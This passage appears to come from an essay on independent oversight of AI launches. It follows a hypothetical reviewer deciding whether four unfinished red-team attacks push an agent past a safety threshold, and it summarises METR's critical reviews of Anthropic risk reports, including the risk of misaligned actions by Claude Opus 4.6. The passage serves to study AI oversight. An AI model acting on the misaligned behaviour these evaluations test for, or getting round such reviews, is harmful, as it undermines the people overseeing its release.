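Suppose the company also has a separate reviewer. He has never worked on the agent, his bonus doesn't depend on the launch, and he reports to a board committee. He receives the raw logs and has the final word on whether a model is below the threshold. He won't count four unfinished attacks as failures, so he treats the threshold as crossed until someone repeats them. The company can wait ten days or release the agent on Tuesday with the extra safeguards.

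METR has challenged a company's reasoning in a similar way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim about automated research. METR thought a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Reviewing another Anthropic report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak. These reviews don't show that the partner role had biased Anthropic's staff. METR also published them after the model's release, whereas the reviewer in the example can act before release.

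He still needs the embedded researcher. The logs record four crashes but not the engineer's remark, and without the remark he might assume the crashes were random. If he read only her report, he might overlook the crashes. He should talk to her and the engineers before he decides.

If two of the four repeated attacks succeed, the score rises to 22 per cent, and the company's rule requires the safeguards. If none succeeds, the score stays at 18 per cent, and the product manager will say the reviewer delayed the launch for nothing. After a few results like that, executives may want a different reviewer, so it matters whether they can replace him without the board committee's consent.
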